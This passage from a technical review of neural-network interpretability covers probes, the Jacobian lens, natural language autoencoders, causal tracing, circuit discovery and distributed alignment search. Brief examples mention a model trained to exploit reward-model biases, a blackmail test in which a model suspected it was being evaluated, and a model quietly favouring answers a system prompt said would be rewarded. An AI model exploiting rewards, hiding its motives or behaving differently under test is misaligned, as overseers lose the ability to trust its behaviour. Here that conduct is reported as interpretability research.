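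They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by retraining the networks with equal weights on every word. The F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as the best possible) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. The network barely benefits from attention on a task like the news one, so its insensitivity to the weights there is little evidence about attention in general.

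Next they trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention. This was possible, but the resulting weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. Finally, they imposed various sets of weights on a simpler network that processed each word without its context, and measured how well it learned the task:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentiment of sentences | Sentiment of film reviews |
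|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were not arbitrary, since another network learned more from them than from weights of its own. Like a probe, this test shows that the weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but it doesn't show how far the LSTM's own output depended on them. On the anaemia task the alternative weights were just as useful as the originals, so the objection that attention doesn't single out one explanation still stands for that task.

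Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients were also an imperfect standard of comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods for scoring the importance of inputs, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Low agreement with one such method is therefore weak evidence against attention. The removal experiments are better evidence because they directly measure a change in the output.

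### What a probe's accuracy depends on

A probe is a trained model, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network had already computed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, such as 17 for "cat" and 4 for "run". They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have computed them, so any success comes from the probe memorising each word's label. A probe that does well on parts of speech and almost as well on random labels provides little evidence about the network.

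This comparison can change which layer looks most important. In ELMo, a recurrent language model, probes predicted parts of speech slightly better from the first layer than from the second, but the gap in accuracy between real and random labels was substantially larger in the second layer.

A control task improves the evidence that information is present, but testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention such as the amnesic probing of Elazar and colleagues. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed two standards for such edits. Completeness is how thoroughly the edit changes the representation of the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

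$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 would score only 0.45. Every method in the comparison traded some of one for more of the other.

Erasing part of speech from BERT illustrates the trade-off, since removing so many directions did considerable damage regardless of which ones they were. A less thorough edit would have disturbed the rest of the model less, but a null result could then have meant that BERT was using the part-of-speech information that remained.

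### The Jacobian lens

A probe can find only the property that the researcher trained it to find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, which produces a ranked list of words for any activation without requiring the researcher to choose a property first. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate state, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It works poorly in early layers, where the model represents information in a different form from the final layer.

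The Jacobian lens replaces the remaining layers with an estimate of their average effect. For a small change to the stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the researchers calculate how the final stream changes at that position and at every later one. They average the result over positions and over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

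$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The model's usual norm rescales the residual stream, and its softmax turns logits into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those the activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts.

When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on this representation of "spider". They measured how much of the activation in the stream lay along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, a swap with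 a randomly chosen alternative produced the answer that fits the alternative in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping intermediate words such as "spider" took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls its number of legs. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8".

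Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to analyse a probe. For each unspoken intermediate, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all intermediates. A combination of a few lens words accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance in the resulting direction. Swapping this part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the lens directions for the concept at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of cases. Most of what the probe measured therefore had little effect on the answer except through the small part that the lens had identified. This comparison favours the lens, because its directions are derived from effects on the output.

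Even the words the lens decodes don't show whether the model uses that information in a given task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and set it four kinds of task. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the activations at the question's tokens changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language. It also changed answers that depended on the language, such as the name of a famous author who wrote in it, which went from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But after the swap, the model still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

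A word's absence from the lens is poor evidence that the model lacks the information. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear in the lens, and swapping them changed its answer.

Some of the lens's errors come from its vocabulary, which contains only single tokens. "Prompt injection" has to appear as two separate words, and a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the network the lists are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace part of the noise to the averaging step, where some token positions contribute very noisy gradients. Their revised version groups similar activations,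 computes a separate Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor lists. It recovers intermediate steps more reliably, but its output is still a list of words.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went further and translated activations into prose. They train two models, both starting as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor (AR in the formula) receives only this description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the error

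$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

A description scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild $h$. The formula does not require the description to be readable, so both models are first trained on ordinary summaries of text, and the verbalizer is penalized if its output departs too far from normal language. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

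These descriptions have led researchers to causes they might not have thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the reply began, and in one case before the word "vodka" had appeared in the prompt. Anthropic's researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

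Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The edit might have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely.

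A second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random vector. The edited text didn't name the number the model then chose, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the choice depended on.

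The descriptions also contain many false statements, at a rate that stayed roughly constant during training. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check accuracy only for claims about the input text. It is unknown whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model intends or believes.

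Some information is missing from the descriptions. In a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail, the model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared less often in the descriptions than in its written reasoning, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. What the descriptions include also depends on the layer. Anthropic had trained one model to exploit known biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models and their biases. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the particular biases that the model had learned, but didn't connect them with reward models.

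Training rewards the verbalizer for reporting whatever helps to rebuild the activation, including information that the rest of the model ignores. Its description, like a probe score, is therefore evidence only that the activation contains the information. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers have to edit the activation and observe the effect.

### Explaining an attention pattern by changing what forms it

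Researchers can also combine reading attention with intervening on it. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2025) studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user has announced a harmful purpose, an effect they call "harm pressure". The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but when a statement of harmful intent preceded the question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

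The model might no longer have represented which answer was correct. To check, the researchers used a feature (a learned direction that stands for one interpretable property) that is normally active on correct answers. In 93% of cases, it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one.

Another possibility was that the model selected the right answer and a later layer reversed it. Certain attention heads normally attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. Under harm pressure, they attended about equally to both options, and often slightly more to the wrong one. The attention pattern was useful here because it placed the problem at or before these heads, but it didn't show what had disturbed them.

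For that, the researchers broke the attention scores into parts. If the stream at the receiving position is a sum of features $f_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and the stream at the source is a sum of features $g_n$ with strengths $b_n$, then the score is a sum over pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, f_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, g_n$$

Each pair of features raises or lowers the attention score by its own amount, and whatever the features fail to capture adds further terms. One feature at the receiving position was normally active when the model detected harm in a request and offered an alternative. This "refuse and redirect" feature interacted with features for harmful content, and the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. Its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible, so it did little to suppress attention to the correct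 answer directly, contrary to the obvious guess.

Subtracting the "refuse and redirect" feature from the activations brought accuracy back up to 93% and shifted the heads' attention back towards the correct answers. Changing only the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. This second result matters because removing a refusal feature everywhere could have helped in many ways unrelated to attention.

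The other half of the proposed mechanism has weaker support. If harm features on the correct option were lowering its score, removing the one the researchers had identified should have restored the correct answer, but it didn't do so consistently. Adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but required changes in more layers. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and its researchers suggest that the model may assess harm across many layers before the result reaches the refusal feature. They also found that parts of the activations their features didn't capture interact with the refusal feature in ways they haven't yet explained.

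## The view that behaviour can be traced to particular components

Many researchers who intervene on networks expect a small part of the network to carry out a given task, and expect patching and ablation to find it. They usually picture the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge joins two nodes when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that carries out the task. If such a circuit exists, someone who wants to know why a model answered "Mary" can study a few dozen heads and ignore most of the rest. Two 2022 studies, one on recalling facts and one on choosing names, did most to establish this view.

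### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method they called causal tracing to find which internal states matter when GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the run by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, to hide which landmark the prompt was about. They then repeated the corrupted run many times, each time restoring the state from the uncorrupted run at one token position and one layer, and recorded how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

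Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state helped most at two sites. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. The other was the last token of the subject, where restoring the state at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At this early site, MLP contributions peaked at 6.6 points and attention contributions at only 1.6.

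To see which later layers used a restored state, Meng and colleagues repeated the restorations while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring states at the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring them at higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not produce this pattern. The low layers apparently mattered because they supplied input to the MLP layers in the middle.

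Meng and colleagues inferred from their tracing results that each middle MLP layer receives a state that identifies the subject and adds properties of that subject memorised in training, and that attention in the high layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also inferred that the weights of these MLP layers store the facts, and tested this by editing the weights. Their method, ROME, treats one matrix of an MLP layer as a lookup table from subjects to properties and rewrites a single entry. After they inserted false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one on 96% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it still gave the right answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. Edits generalised best when made at the subject's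 last token in the middle layers. This matched the tracing results, and Meng and colleagues took it as confirmation of where the facts are stored, but later editing experiments undermined that inference.

Later work supports the finding that the subject's last token is important. Lincroft and colleagues, for example, changed the output from "Rome" to "Paris" by patching the state at "Tower". The evidence for a peak in the middle MLP layers is weaker, since Zhang and Nanda found a much smaller peak when they replaced the subject with another one instead of adding noise. Researchers have also applied the methods to other models, but these applications do little to test the original hypothesis. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used ROME on an architecture without attention layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts in a toy model and found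 that the first MLP layer mattered more than the second, but the model had only two layers, so it could not be used to test for a peak in the middle layers.

### The circuit for choosing a name

The other study, *Interpretability in the Wild*, explains how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and similar prompts. The model prefers "Mary" to "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A person could solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and giving the other. The researchers identified 26 attention heads that do something similar. They found them by path patching backwards from the output, starting with the heads that affect the logits directly and then looking for the heads that feed those. In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are:

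1. *Detecting the repeated name.* At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Other heads do the same job by a longer route. A previous token head copies "John" to the position of the next word, "went", and an induction head at the second "John" uses this label to find that position.
2. *Suppressing it.* At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John". What they write enters the queries of the next group of heads and makes those heads attend less to "John".
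3. *Copying the answer.* Three name mover heads, also at "to", give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to.

Some heads fit this algorithm less neatly. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, which may prevent overconfident predictions. Backup name movers take over if a researcher removes the regular ones.

The researchers tested the copying role separately from the attention pattern. They took the model's early state at a name's position, passed it through a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. For each name mover, that name ranked among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

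The duplicate token and induction heads mainly supply the S-inhibition heads with the *position* of the first "John", which steers the name mover heads' attention away from it. Attention patterns would have been misleading here, because the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", which suggests that they pass on the name. The researchers replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from other sentences. When the other sentence had the first mention of the repeated name in a different place, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When it had a different name in the same place, the logit difference fell by less than 8% as much.

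The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. The researchers inserted a short sentence about Mary's good day before the one in which John gives away the milk. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

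### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference of circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ that of the full model. Their first criterion, faithfulness, asks whether the two are close:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

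This is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. If two groups of heads can each do the job alone, a circuit containing only one of them will perform well. The second criterion, completeness, therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when the same heads $K$ are missing from both:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

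The circuit has far too many subsets to test them all. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But when the researchers searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time to $K$, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (This percentage equals the faithfulness score by coincidence.) The circuit therefore fails this test. The subsets responsible mixed heads from several classes in ways the researchers could not interpret.

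Minimality, the third criterion, asks whether every head is needed. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ should be large}$$

Every head passed, but the bar was low, and for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness by itself establishes little. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads differed from the full model by only 0.1, less than the 26-head circuit did. One likely reason is that leaving out heads that work against the right answer compensates for leaving out others that support it. The simpler circuit did much worse on completeness when tested with random subsets and whole classes of heads.

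The 26 heads make up 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position, though this figure excludes the MLP layers, which the researchers left in place. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them stopped the model from performing the task.

Later work has kept the main roles in this account. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses the name movers and S-inhibition heads as its reference for the task. How far these roles extend to other models is less clear. In GPT-2 medium, the original researchers again found a small set of heads that affect the logits directly, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

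### Automating the search

Finding the name circuit took a great deal of manual patching. ACDC, the algorithm introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automates this step once a researcher has chosen the prompts, the metric and the units. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing one edge at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current circuit and $H'$ the circuit without that edge, ACDC discards the edge for good when

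$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier manual work had already found all 68.

ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. In the name task, it missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its metric, and found them with $D_{KL}$ only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it recovered the exact circuits when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly when it replaced them with values from corrupted prompts.

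ACDC also needs a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching, introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, uses the gradient approximation to score all the edges at once and keeps those with the highest scores. It can't use $D_{KL}$ as its metric, because $D_{KL}$ is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient is zero for every edge. Although the method estimates individual effects poorly, it recovered the manually identified circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Running ACDC on the edges it kept improved the result.

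Both methods judge edges one at a time. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced, learns which edges to keep together. Each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ has a dial $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the clean value $y_j$ with the corrupted value $\tilde y_j$:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} \big[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j\big]\Big)$$

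Training adjusts the dial on each edge to turn off as many edges as possible while preserving the model's predictions. A cutoff then sets each dial to 0 or 1. On a varied version of the name task, the resulting circuit was as faithful as the next-best method's, with 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, a circuit with fewer than 0.04% of the 3.88 million edges matched the model's performance at evaluating logical expressions.

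Using manually identified circuits as the standard of success assumes that people found the right edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that they probably missed some edges and included unnecessary ones.

### How the benchmark scores circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, avoid this problem in most of their tests by comparing circuits with the model's own behaviour. Their faithfulness score is

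$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge corrupted. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the model. Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, so that no single threshold decides the comparison. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two final scores are

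$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR is higher when a circuit contains parts that help with the task, while CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. A circuit without the negative name movers can score well on CPR by preferring the right name more strongly than the full model does, but this counts as an error under CMD. One method's circuits for the name task in Gemma-2 had a CPR of 3.20, meaning that on average they preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did.

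The CMD scores below come from three of the benchmark's task-model combinations. The "five-step" method takes gradients at several points between the two prompts. The last method infers an edge when one component's output resembles another's input, without intervening on the model.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
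| Edge attribution | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Five-step edge attribution | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution to whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Similarity of vectors | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Small sets of edges reproduce these behaviours in newer models as well as GPT-2. Circuits made of whole components do worse, partly because the benchmark counts a head as all its outgoing edges, which makes these circuits large. The poor result for exact patching in Qwen is more surprising. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples, and they note that the effect of removing each edge alone may not predict the effect of removing many together.

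Another test used a model trained to implement a known circuit for the name task, so the edges a method finds can be checked against the correct ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.81, random scoring 0.44, and exact patching 0.28.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains from a competition on the same benchmark. One team raised CPR by averaging several methods. Another noticed that some edges helped on some samples of a task and hurt on others. It discarded these unstable edges and used a better method to choose among the rest, which produced circuits that closely matched the full model.

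### Two studies from 2026

Researchers now often try to find out what an important component contributes and at what stage. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) asked when a model picks an option in a multiple-choice question and when it works out which letter to give. Earlier studies had patched mainly at the last token, so they could have missed a decision made earlier.

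Researchers trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B as the models answered multiple-choice questions. In the middle layers, a probe could identify the winning option at the line break after the last option, before the prompt reached the word "Answer". When the researchers reassigned the letters without changing the order of the options, the probe at the line break still tracked the winning option's position in the list but no longer its letter. Close to the answer, the probe tracked the letter instead of the position. This suggests that the model first selects an option and then looks up its letter.

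The interventions support only part of this account. Wong and colleagues patched just the part of the activation that the probe reads. This recovered almost none of the original answer at the line break after the last option, but more than 100% at the opening bracket immediately before the letter. The winner is readable at the line break, but this patch gives no evidence that the model uses it there.

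Another patch gives the first stage better support. After each option, one direction in the activations indicates whether that option is correct. In prompts where the correct option had a new letter, Wong and colleagues changed only the activation along this direction, so that the option with the *old* letter was marked as correct. This recovered 87% of the old letter's lost logit in Llama and 45% in Qwen. The models apparently use their assessment of each option, though perhaps not the summary that the probe found at the end of the list.

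In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used pairs of prompts to separate the roles of attention and the MLP when Llama2-7B assembles a word from fragments. They measured success by how closely the model's late state resembled its state for the same word as a single token. The model assembles "po" and "or" into "poor", but fails with "err" and "or". Because both end in the same token, the difference has to reach the final position through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap to the state for "poor". In pairs that shared their first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%.

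Three heads together closed 39% of the gap in the first kind of pair. The strongest closed 17% alone and the other two closed 7% together, so adding these separate effects would have underestimated the combined effect. Nearly all of the effect came from the values the heads copied, and patching their attention patterns changed almost nothing. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models, but the process took one to ten layers depending on the model.

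### From "this part matters" to "this part does it"

An intervention can show that a component matters for the difference between two sets of prompts. Concluding that the component carries out the task requires assuming that the rest of the network contributes nothing essential. The tests above make this hard to check, because they leave much of the rest working. The name circuit kept all its MLP layers, and the averages that replaced other heads still carried the grammar of the sentence. Automated methods fill the missing edges with values from a matched prompt, which contain everything the two prompts have in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits found this way typically stop working when zeros replace those values. This failure means that the evidence for how the model outputs Mary rather than John is much stronger than the evidence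 for how it outputs a name at all. It doesn't prove that the circuit is wrong, because the zeros do damage of their own.

The view also assumes that one main mechanism produces the behaviour and that it works in much the same way on every prompt. An average logit difference can't establish either assumption. Chen and colleagues dispute the first because they found very different circuits that perform the same task. The edges that help on some samples and hurt on others count against the second.

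Finally, naming a component explains a behaviour only if one also knows what the component contributes. Induction heads were already known for helping a model repeat earlier text, but in the name circuit they mainly supply a name's position. The researchers had to vary the name and its position separately to discover this, because neither the heads' importance nor their attention patterns revealed it. Varying them separately in effect tests a variable that several heads carry jointly.

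## The view that causes are variables spread across many components

In the name circuit, several heads jointly carried the position of the repeated name. Some researchers expect most behaviours to work like this. They look for the variables of an algorithm, such as "the position of the first John" or "whether the price is above the limit", and how each depends on the others. A variable may lie along directions shared by many neurons, without matching any particular head, neuron or layer. Patching a whole component can then change several variables at once, or only part of the intended one.

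### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. Correct totals can't confirm this, because adding in any other order gives the same totals. She needs an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input. Her base input is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and her source input is (4, 5, 6), which sums to 15. In the algorithm, replacing the base value of $S$ with the source value gives $9 + 3 = 12$. She then copies the activations she thinks hold $S$ from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network also outputs 12.

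The operation is the same as in activation patching, but the prediction is more specific because the predicted answer differs from both runs' original outputs. An output of 6 would mean that the swap did nothing, and an output of 15 would mean that it carried over all three numbers.

One correct prediction is still weak evidence. If the activations held $b + c$ instead, the swap would give $1 + 11$, which is also 12. A source input of (4, 7, 9) separates the two hypotheses, since swapping $a + b$ would give 14 and swapping $b + c$ would give 17. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

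$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output after swap } k = \text{algorithm's output after swap } k\big]$$

If every base input served as its own source, the swaps would change nothing and the IIA would equal ordinary accuracy.

Causal abstraction is the exact relation that this score approximates. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as

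$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions on one into interventions on the other. The equation has to hold for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. One can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and both routes must lead to the same values.

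Geiger and colleagues use this relation to connect methods that researchers had developed separately. Activation patching is an interchange intervention. Path patching is a nested interchange intervention, which takes its replacement value from a run that already contains another swap. Mediation analysis corresponds to a three-variable algorithm in which the input affects the output only through the mediator, so a perfect match would require a direct effect of zero. On this account, a successful patch supports only a very coarse algorithm.

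### Variables that no single neuron holds

Hierarchical equality is a common test case in this literature. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results.

In a small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand for this task, two neurons compare the first pair of objects. One computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and the other $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero exactly when the objects match. Either neuron alone can also be zero when the objects differ, so only the two together hold the variable "the first pair matches".

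Geiger, Harding and Icard report that earlier work on a network that learned the task by training found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. Rotating the coordinate system of a hidden layer was enough to reveal the variables.

The adding network illustrates why a rotation helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two neurons store $S$ and $c$ as the mixtures $0.8S - 0.6c$ and $0.6S + 0.8c$, and that later layers recover both values and add them.

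| Run | First neuron | Second neuron | $S$ | $c$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 0.6 | 4.2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 3.6 | 10.2 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Base, first neuron swapped | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Base, second neuron swapped | 0.6 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| Base, direction for $S$ swapped | 5.4 | 7.8 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Swapping either neuron changes both variables and gives an answer that fits no sensible algorithm. Someone who patched only individual neurons might conclude that the network never computes $a + b$. Swapping along the direction for $S$ changes both neurons, keeps $c$ the same and produces 12.

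### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. In a notation close to that of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, the patched activation is

$$\hat h = W^{-1}\big((I - D)\,W h_{\text{base}} + D\,W h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

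The matrix $W$ rotates both activations into new coordinates. $D$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that picks out the coordinates assigned to the variable, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula takes those coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, then rotates the result back so the network can continue its run. If $W = I$, this is ordinary neuron patching.

Training adjusts $W$ to make the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts after the swap. If $c^{(k)}$ is that answer for the $k$th example and $x^{(k)}$ is the base input, training minimises

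$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\big(c^{(k)} \mid x^{(k)}, \hat h^{(k)}\big)$$

In the adder example above, $c^{(k)}$ would be 12. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher then measures IIA on swaps she did not use in training.

Unlike a probe, DAS selects a subspace for its effect on the output. This creates a risk, because any subspace that produces the right answers will satisfy the training objective, whether or not the model normally uses it. Grant and colleagues cite evidence that even a linear swap can succeed by activating directions that normally stay dormant.

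The early successes came from small networks trained for one task. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They replaced the remaining brute-force parts of the search with learned parameters, so the number of dimensions to swap was also learned. The task was to judge whether a price lay between two limits, which Alpaca could do without further training. They found that Alpaca used an algorithm with two true-or-false variables, most naturally whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. The same alignment still held when they changed the inputs and the instructions, so it was not specific to one prompt.

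### Binding words to roles

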